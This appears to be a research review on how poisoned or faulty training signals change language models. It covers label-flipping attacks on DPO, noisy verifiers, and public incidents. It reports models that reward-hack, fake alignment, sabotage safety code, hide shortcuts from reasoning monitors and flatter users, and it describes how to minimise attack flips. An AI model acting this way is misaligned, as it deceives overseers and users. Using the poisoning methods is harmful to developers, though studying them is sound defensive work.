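This is roughly like training one new layer on top of a frozen language model. For a preference pair, let $v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$, and let $z$ be the winner's implicit score minus the loser's. With the correct label, the gradient of the DPO loss is $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v$. With the label swapped, it is $\beta\sigma(z)\,v$. The difference is

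$$\beta\sigma(z)\,v+\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v=\beta v.$$

The score $z$ cancels, so a flip changes the gradient by the same vector however much the model has already learned. A flip removes a push in the right direction and adds one in the wrong direction, so the size of the change depends on the sum of their weights, which is always 1. In the earlier example, the correct label had a weight of 0.12 and the swapped one 0.88. In a full language model, the vector changes during training, so the result is only an approximate guide.

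It makes random flips easy to analyse. Suppose each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. At the start of DPO, $z=0$ for every pair, so a correct label contributes $-\tfrac12\beta v$. The expected gradient over all pairs is then

$$\sum_i\left(-\tfrac12\beta v_i+\varepsilon\beta v_i\right)=(1-2\varepsilon)\sum_i\left(-\tfrac12\beta v_i\right).$$

On average, random label flips weaken the first step without changing its direction. The step keeps 68% of its strength if 16% of labels are wrong, the rough upper estimate given earlier for InstructGPT's labellers, and none if 50% are wrong.

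Systematic errors require calculating the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ separately for each subject. In the earlier example of swapped medical labels, the average factor of 0.8 looks harmless, but the factor for medical advice is −1.

### Why chosen flips do more damage

Since the effects of flips add up, an attacker can look for pairs whose vectors point the same way. A hundred vectors of equal length add up to a vector a hundred times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but typically only about ten times as long if their directions are unrelated.

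Yang and colleagues use this to find the smallest number of flips that could work. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters $\theta^\dagger$, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss there. Training settles at $\theta^\dagger$ only if the flips cancel $g^\dagger$, and each flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of its length. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

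flips. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gradient of length 20, that is 100. Some targets are out of reach altogether, because no combination of the existing pairs cancels the gradient. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, but on 50 real pairs with a known solution of seven flips, a simple search found all seven in under a millisecond.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also get the same effect as an existing attack while flipping fewer labels. Suppose a reward model has $n$ fixed features and is trained on $N$ pairs. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $v_i$, and let $\zeta$ list the change in each pair's label. Any two attacks with the same $\Phi\zeta$ produce the same reward model. Since $\Phi\zeta$ has only $n$ entries and the attacker chooses $N$ changes,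 a large dataset allows many equivalent attacks, and a standard optimisation method can find the one that changes the labels least.

On synthetic data, the reduction in the number of label flips needed grew faster with dataset size when the original flips were random than when an attack had chosen them carefully. Far fewer chosen flips would give the same reward model as the random ones.

Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on real datasets, starting from an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. The method reduced the number of flips by 8–13% on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20–30% on one of 160,800. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had too few pairs relative to the number of features. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, it made one model's answers 27% longer instead of 55%. Still, a large preference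 dataset doesn't by itself protect against the attack, because it gives the attacker more pairs to choose from.

Adding new pairs is a different problem from flipping existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many pairs an attacker must add to bring a model close to a chosen target on every prompt. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This supports the earlier suggestion that a broad change takes far more poisoned data than a backdoor.

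Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to its reference model under attack than training with a reward model does, especially when the target is far away. In the backdoor experiments, however, DPO was easier to poison. The theory assumes that the attacker can write a pair with any desired difference in features and that training reaches the exact optimum, but in practice PPO can fall well short of it.

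### How much robust training recovers

Flipping preference labels at random did much less harm than flipping deliberately chosen ones in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The researchers trained a log-linear model on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels. They either chose the pairs at random, took those with the longest vectors $v$, or picked flips that would push the model towards the opposite of what it learned from clean labels. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean model's choices and the corrupted model's on new prompts, each with 100 possible responses.

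| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the longest vectors | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DPO with a penalty for moving far from its starting point | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| DPO without the 30% of pairs with the longest vectors | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Both the penalty and the removal | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

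With ordinary DPO, targeted flips had seven times the effect of the same number of random ones. The best method for random noise was also the worst for targeted flips, and the formula shows why. If $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary loss on a pair, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

At the start of training, this correction multiplies every gradient by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 2.5 when $\varepsilon=0.3$. Random flips at that rate shrink the average gradient to 0.4 of its proper size, so the correction restores it exactly. But if the flips are targeted, they turn the gradient towards the attacker's goal, and the correction multiplies that effect by 2.5 too.

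Removing the pairs with the longest vectors worked very well when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs. It failed against targeted flips, only 42% of which were among the pairs removed. The penalty limited the damage from targeted flips, but it also moved the model by 0.069 when every label was correct. In a smaller test with 5% targeted flips, the model trained with the penalty was further from the clean model than the one trained without it (0.030 against 0.015 on the Reddit data). The penalty therefore helps only if the attack is fairly large, and a developer may not know whether it is.

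Yang and colleagues chose the 30% rate as a severe test. Their model uses features from a small frozen text encoder. They measure how far the model's choices move, but not whether its values change. A random error could shift many choices slightly without favouring any value, while a targeted error of the same size could be confined to one subject.

### When a noisy verifier reverses learning

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-positive rate, $f_p$, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, $f_n$, is the share of correct answers it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a correct answer earns $1-f_n$ on average and a wrong answer earns $f_p$. The gap between them is

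$$J=(1-f_n)-f_p=1-f_p-f_n.$$

Only this gap affects the direction of learning, because methods like Olmo 3's compare answers to the same prompt. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 80% | 30% | 0.5 | Slower learning in the right direction |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | −0.1 | Learning in the wrong direction |

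The second verifier still accepts half of all correct answers. It does harm because it accepts wrong answers slightly more often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast this happens for GRPO, which also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ that standard deviation, then

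$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, and the model eventually reaches the same end point as it would with a perfect verifier. When $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1. When $J$ is zero, the model drifts without learning anything.

With $J=0.5$, learning takes about twice as many steps, but the exact factor depends on how accurate the model already is. For the first verifier in the table, the formula gives a factor of 2.0 when the model is right half the time and 2.9 when it is right 90% of the time. Late in training, the error rate falls in proportion to $1/t$ if the verifier rejects some correct answers, compared with $1/t^2$ for a perfect verifier. Because training eventually stops, a noisy verifier can leave some errors that would in theory disappear with more steps.

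Rad and colleagues checked the threshold by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks with artificial noise. Accuracy on new tasks rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

The formula should also apply to a judge that scores honesty or harmlessness, with "honest" or "harmless" in place of "correct". A judge that accepts 80% of honest answers and 30% of dishonest ones would still make the model more honest, but more slowly. None of these studies tested this prediction, which assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every dishonest answer.

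But the same theory predicts that, among answers that earn equal rewards, GRPO favours whichever the model already gives most often, until that answer replaces the others. Suppose a model gives two acceptable answers to a moral question, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. The theory predicts that training with a flawless verifier that accepts both would turn this mild moral leaning from earlier stages into a consistent one. In a variant that penalises the size of each step, the two answers keep their relative shares.

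### Why two experiments on noisy rewards seem to disagree

Two papers from 2026 have results that are closer than their titles suggest. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) concluded that current methods cannot make up for poor data. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) reported little loss with up to 20% noise.

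Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write Python programs, each of which had to pass three tests. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of answers to one prompt. Without this noise, the average score on new problems was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% noise, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially from 40%. These estimates are quite uncertain because each setting had only three to six runs and there were only 90 test problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

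Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model on problems where some or all of the reference answers were wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Plesner and colleagues used different tasks and models and found a similarly small drop at 10% noise, about 0.6 points.

The type of noise explains much of the remaining difference. Plesner and colleagues chose errors at random each time the model trained on a prompt. If a group's rewards were inverted once, the rewards for that prompt would probably be correct the next time, and with a noise rate of 20%, $J$ is 0.6 for every prompt. A wrong reference answer stays wrong throughout training, so the verifier rejects every correct answer to that problem. Then $f_n=1$ and $J=-f_p$, which can never be positive. A dataset with 10% wrong references has a high average $J$, but on one problem in ten the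 model can learn only the wrong answer.

The wrong references also happened to be easy to learn, because the mathematics model had produced them itself and they were mistakes it already tended to make. Training on them reinforced those mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong references than on clean data, and its answers became less varied.

The theory does not explain one of Zhu and Kang's results. They also used random numbers as reference answers, which a model would almost never give, so $J$ should have been close to zero and little should have changed. Instead, accuracy fell 7–28% below that of the untrained model.

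Labeling errors explain another part of the dispute. An earlier study had found that a model trained entirely on "incorrect" answers scored within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and excluded 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct. Some matched valid solutions missing from the dataset, and others were in a different format. Once these were removed, training on wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. This finding doesn't undermine Plesner and colleagues' result, because they started with working tests and inverted the outcomes themselves.

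Errors at the same rate can do different amounts of harm. The next table shows Plesner and colleagues' best scores for Qwen3 8B with 10% noise and with each of two judge models in place of the tests. Each judge result comes from a single run.

| Source of the reward | Best score on new problems |
|---|---|
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| All results inverted for 10% of groups | 0.891 |
| All results inverted for 10% of individual answers | 0.864 |
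| 10% of individual test results inverted | 0.854 |
| Judge model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 |
| Judge model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 |

Inverting the rewards for 10% of groups leaves the other 90% untouched. If each answer instead has a separate 10% chance of inversion, only 43% of groups of eight have no inverted rewards. One wrong reward also distorts the credit given to the other answers in its group.

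The small judge did far more damage than any of the artificial noise at 10%. It may have made more mistakes, but its mistakes also depended on the answer, so the same ones could recur during training. Human errors can be just as persistent. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one. On their mathematics data with 50% noise, none of the algorithms they tried helped, including one that corrects for random errors. As with the corrected DPO loss, a method built for independent errors can fail when the errors follow a pattern.

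Both studies measured only whether code and answers were correct. For values, the closest equivalent to a wrong reference answer is a mistaken rule in a constitution used for grading, because the grader applies it every time the subject comes up. An inconsistent judge is closer to the random noise in Plesner and colleagues' study. The comparison suggests that developers should worry more about a mistaken rule than an inconsistent judge, even if the rule affects fewer answers.

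### Faults that the model can exploit

A verifier can also go from good to bad during training without anyone changing it. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct programs, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and every program that uses a certain trick to fool the tests. At first, half of the model's answers are correct, 49% are ordinary mistakes and 1% use the trick. The false-positive rate is

$$\frac{0.49\times0.05+0.01\times1}{0.5}=0.069,$$

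so $J=1-0.069-0.1=0.83$, which looks excellent. But the trick earns more than an honest solution, so training makes it more common. Once nearly all the wrong answers use it, the false-positive rate is close to 1 and $J$ is about −0.1. Rad and colleagues note that both error rates can drift as the model changes. A developer who measures them only before training would miss this, and so needs to keep checking the verifier against the model's current answers.

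Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is given. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a hack only if the model tries it, so earlier training stages affect how dangerous a faulty reward is. MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers made use of this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about reward hacks, through extra documents or its prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training.

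The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also started to misbehave in ways the tests had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and, in 12% of attempts, tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Measuring only coding accuracy would not have revealed that faulty programming rewards had changed the model's behavior in other situations.

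Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. For the third, changing one line of the prompt cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. What the model learned from cheating therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt presented it as wrong.

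The researchers deliberately gave the model information about hacks and chose environments where those hacks worked. Their results show that a faulty reward can cause broad misalignment, but not how often this happens by accident. The harm required both faulty tests and knowledge of how to fool them, so fixing the tests or withholding that knowledge could have reduced it.

Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to care about the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained each checkpoint to believe that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

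An attacker might be able to change such a model's behaviour without altering the reward code, using only documents that falsely describe what the grader rewards. The change could extend to tasks that the grader never scores.

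## Reports of training errors in deployed models

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of mistakes in their own training. These accounts can cover full-size models and complete pipelines, which few experiments do. But a company rarely trains a second copy of a commercial model without the mistake, so it usually has no control group. It has to work out the cause from its records and from comparisons between versions that also differ in other ways.

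Four of the five cases below are errors, and the fifth is a claim of deliberate poisoning. Two of the errors happened in research runs and never reached users, but a commercial pipeline could have the same faults.

| Case | Component blamed | Reached users? | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature metaphors in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Reward for one personality | Yes, in several models | Comparison of scores and outputs |
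| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | User-feedback reward and other changes | Yes, for a few days | The company's early assessment |
| Silent shortcuts at Google, 2026 | Penalty applied to written reasoning | No | A similar run without the fault |
| Reversed reward at OpenAI, 2019 | Reward code | No | A known bug |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Text in a public code repository | Claimed | The model's replies |

### A reward that favoured goblins

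ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and until March 2026 one of the options was "Nerdy". OpenAI trained its models for this option with a reward for a playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers with creature words scored higher than answers to the same problem without them, compared with about half expected if these words had no effect on the score.

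The reward applied only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to other conversations. During training, mentions of the word rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. We would expect this if training multiplied the odds of the word by a similar factor everywhere. The absolute increase would then be large in the Nerdy personality, where the word was already common, and small elsewhere.

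The habit could also spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as SFT examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for a later model, GPT-5.5. A simple calculation shows how such a loop could behave. Let $r_g$ be how often the finished model of generation $g$ uses a word, and $s$ the share of the next model's SFT data that comes from its outputs. Let $r_0$ be the word's frequency in the rest of that data, and $m$ the factor by which reinforcement learning multiplies its use. If SFT reproduces the frequency in its data, then

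$$r_{g+1}=m\,\big[s\,r_g+(1-s)\,r_0\big].$$

The habit grows with every generation if $ms$ is greater than 1 and levels off if it is less than 1. With $m=1.5$ and no reused outputs ($s=0$), the word becomes 1.5 times as common as in ordinary data, and with $s=0.5$ it eventually becomes three times as common. Removing the reward sets $m$ to 1, but the next model still keeps a fraction $s$ of the excess. These values are invented, but they illustrate why it helps to both remove the reward and clean the data, as OpenAI did.

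Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. The reward's effect is hard to measure from these figures because OpenAI also instructed Nerdy to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which OpenAI says partly explains the style. The spread of these mentions to conversations without the instructions is better evidence of the reward's effect.

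OpenAI first noticed the problem in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so the company checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

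OpenAI found the connection to Nerdy only after it launched GPT-5.4, when mentions rose further and it investigated again. It withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first check, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin.

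As a stopgap, OpenAI told the version of GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, to avoid mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. The company had examined the data and found that the last four were also verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

A liking for goblins is barely a value, but a value could spread the same way. If the reward had slightly favoured answers that agreed with the user's politics, that tendency could have spread to other conversations and into later training data. It would also have been harder to find. OpenAI could count goblins by searching for a word, but in the experiments on hidden traits, even a careful search of the data usually failed to find them.

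### User feedback and a sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is a clearer change of values than the goblin case, because the model favoured pleasing people over being honest or useful to them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update to several changes combined. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, changed the use of memory, and included more recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes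 prefer an answer that agrees with them.

The formula for the optimal PPO model shows how several acceptable changes could add up to a bad one. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. The table uses $\beta=0.1$, and all the figures are invented.

| Changes made | Lead of the candid answer | Factor applied to the odds of flattery |
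|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Any two | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| All three | −0.2 | 7.4 |

A developer who tested each change separately would conclude that all three were safe, and testing them in pairs would not reveal the problem either. OpenAI tests changes independently, then combines them and evaluates the combined model before launch, so that evaluation should have caught the error.

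OpenAI's tests before launch did not catch the update's sycophancy, partly because one of them relied on the same kind of data as the new reward. In that test, OpenAI showed the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with those of other users. A model trained to earn approval would naturally do well on such ratings. The results of the other automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary ones.

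Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The company's model spec already discouraged sycophancy, but that did not prevent the error.

OpenAI gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a small change in the average answer would have reached many people.

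OpenAI found this error much faster than it found the goblins. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a commercial post-training update can change a model's values within one release, but weaker evidence about which component was responsible. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed, and it doesn't describe retraining the model without the user-feedback reward. It had first attributed the problem simply to too much attention to short-term feedback. Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap, but neither separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

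### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. Rewarding or punishing this reasoning could teach the model to hide its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

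Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of a small training run that contained an error. The run did not contribute to any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Google later used it as a rough experiment to estimate how training on written reasoning affects a model.

Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its answers. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

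We can combine these figures if we assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their typical features.

| Reward hacks, per 100 at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%. The model may have used fewer of these terms even when it mentioned a hack, or the two measures may count different things. Either way, counting suspicious words would have given the wrong impression of how often the model cheated.

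Google also did a similar run after it had stopped showing the model's reasoning to whatever assigned the reward, and in that run mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the decline, rather than something else that changes over a long run. None of the other companies' accounts here includes a comparison as close to a control. However, the two runs may have differed in other ways, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google as saying only that the comparison gives evidence for this explanation.

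Faults of this kind deserve extra concern because they make corruption in other components harder to detect from the model's reasoning. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned and none that it hid would catch 89% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 64% at the end.

### A reversed sign and a habit of copying

The best-known reward bug occurred in 2019, when OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, on human preferences. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text that people would rate lowest.

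Reversing the reward usually produces gibberish, which is easy to spot. This bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the combined effect was that the text stayed fluent. In the notation used earlier, the run in effect maximised

$$-\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

on average. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(-r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$, so it still prefers natural text but now prefers the worst of it. In the earlier example, where a score 0.5 points higher multiplied a response's odds against another by 148, the reversed reward would divide them by 148 instead. Without written reasons or any new data, one mistake in the code changes the ratio between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000.

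The form of the damage depended on the instructions to the human raters. OpenAI had told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward trained the model to write nothing else. A reward that precisely identifies forbidden behaviour therefore also gives a precise target if someone reverses it.

The sign error affected every response in training and made the model's output as bad as the reward could make it. The researchers slept through the run and discovered the problem once it had finished. The output was so extreme that they didn't need a special test to notice it. A commercial developer would almost certainly notice a model like this before release. A sign error in one of many rewards, or on one topic, could be much less obvious.

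The same project also had a less obvious error in its instructions to raters. For summaries, OpenAI had asked them only to make sure that the text was accurate. The raters tended to prefer sentences copied straight from the original, which are accurate almost by definition, and the models learned to copy. This happened without a bug or careless raters. OpenAI collected 60,000 labels for the summaries, but collecting more under the same instructions would probably have taught the models to copy even more reliably.

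The two errors are close to the extremes of how wrong a reward can be. In the theory of noisy verifiers, reversing a perfect verifier gives $J=-1$, the worst possible value. With the copying error, the reward still measures accuracy correctly but mismeasures what makes a summary useful. Most of the model's training still works in that case, so the model doesn't collapse in a way that would alert anyone.

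### Whether planted text changed DeepSeek R1

The four errors above were accidents. The best-known claim that somebody deliberately poisoned a commercial language model concerns DeepSeek R1, which generated some of Olmo 3's training data. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1 by putting malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training.

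The security researcher Marco Figueroa first made the claim in posts on X on January 29, 2025. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) gave a fuller version on February 6 in *Poison in the Pipeline*, on the website of 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI. Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. When a user gave R1 a short request that referred to this work, the model dropped its usual restrictions, apparently without searching the web. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository.

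They also point to the timing, which adds little evidence. In July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, suggested that planted text would take around six months to show up in new models. R1's behaviour fitted that prediction, but so would nearly any jailbreak found in a new model in early 2025.

The argument claims both that R1's training data included the repository and that the repository caused R1 to comply. The first claim is quite plausible, since developers train on large amounts of public code, but nobody has confirmed it from the training data. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from social media or news stories and imitated the style that the request described.

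The second claim is harder to support, because R1 may have complied anyway. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported that other researchers got past DeepSeek's safeguards every time they tried. A successful jailbreak is good evidence of poisoning only if it would probably have failed on an unpoisoned model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{not poisoned}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{not poisoned})}\times\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{not poisoned})}.$$

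Suppose the request always works on a poisoned model and works 90% of the time on an unpoisoned one. Seeing it work should move someone who initially thought poisoning was 50% likely to only about 53%. The 90% is a guess, because the researchers tested other prompts, but the weak safeguards clearly make the result less informative.

Figueroa and Pliny's article doesn't report two simple tests of whether the repository worked. One is to replace Pliny's name with an invented one in otherwise identical requests. The other is to try the original request on a model trained before the repository existed. If only R1 complied, and only when the request used the real name, the case that the repository worked would be much stronger. The article is also not an independent check, because Pliny co-wrote it.

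A similar case from the same period suggests another explanation, indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while answering. Pliny said a short prompt had jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max by making its search tool fetch text that Pliny had put online months before. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that some observers called this data poisoning, although Pliny did not. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, but added that it could become data poisoning if a model were trained on the repositories containing the text.

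Prompt injection doesn't change the model's parameters, and it stops working when the model no longer reads the injected text. Figueroa and Pliny say that R1 did not need a live connection, which would rule out prompt injection in that case. This would show that the behaviour came from the model itself, but not which training data caused it.

There is reasonable evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak and knew something about Pliny, but very little evidence that the repository changed its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' pretraining backdoor for harmful requests did not survive post-training, which is another reason for caution. Even if the claim about R1 is true, it would show only that a particular request exposed a weakness, not that public text had changed the model's values across ordinary conversations.

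An older example of users changing a live system is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Users got it to produce racist remarks and Holocaust denial, which Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 attributed to poisoned training data in comments to The Stack. The cause was easier to recognise in Tay's case because people were openly feeding it the material.

### Why rewards appear so often

All four errors involve rewards or the instructions behind them. This may be only because faults in rewards are the easiest to notice, so it doesn't show that rewards are the most dangerous component. Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini's training stages doesn't settle whether they are, because the rewards in it worked as intended.

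A faulty reward often changes the model during training, so a developer can compare outputs from before and after the change. The developer can also score old answers again to see which ones the reward favoured. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins this way. A fault in the pretraining data, however, is present in every model built on that data, so there may be no earlier version without it to compare against, and users would assume the resulting behaviour is normal for the model.

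Obvious errors are also more likely to be reported than subtle ones. Suppose a company makes 10 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and finds 9 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones. It would know of more obvious errors than subtle ones, although the subtle ones were ten times as common. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the bias probably exists, because goblins and extreme flattery attract complaints, while a slight preference for one side of a political question usually doesn't.

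Some properties go unchecked because no test for them exists yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability came later. A training error that produced a similar change would have gone unnoticed for the same reason.

Companies then choose which of the errors they find to publish. OpenAI had little choice about publishing the GPT-4o error, since millions of people had already seen it. The goblins were mostly harmless and made a good story. A company would be less willing to describe an error that exposed it to lawsuits or showed attackers a weakness it had not fixed. The lack of published cases about constitutions or data-writing models is therefore weak evidence that those components are safe.

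Developers could make their reports of training errors more informative by retraining the model without the suspected cause. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could have repeated the post-training without the user-feedback reward and measured how much of the sycophancy remained. Repeating pretraining would cost far more, so published reports are likely to stay more precise about rewards than about pretraining data, even if companies become more open.

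## Security analyses of what attackers can reach and what protection costs

The errors that companies publish show which faults people notice, but an attacker would choose a component mainly by how easy it is to reach and how likely anyone is to find the tampering. Several policy researchers have compared the routes into a training pipeline on these grounds. They relied on judgement, because nobody has measured how often each route would work at a real company. Only the work on secret loyalties includes experiments.

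### Why Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning first

Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main danger, whether in pretraining or post-training. An outsider can poison pretraining data just by publishing text, but can't control whether the text survives the filters or has the intended effect. Poisoning post-training data usually takes inside access, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check post-training data less strictly, because companies expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

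Outsiders can reach some post-training data too. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a developer trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, users could coax slanted answers from the chatbot and then give them a thumbs-up.

Their case for pretraining relies partly on the claim about DeepSeek R1, for which the evidence is weak. The finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor supports their case better.

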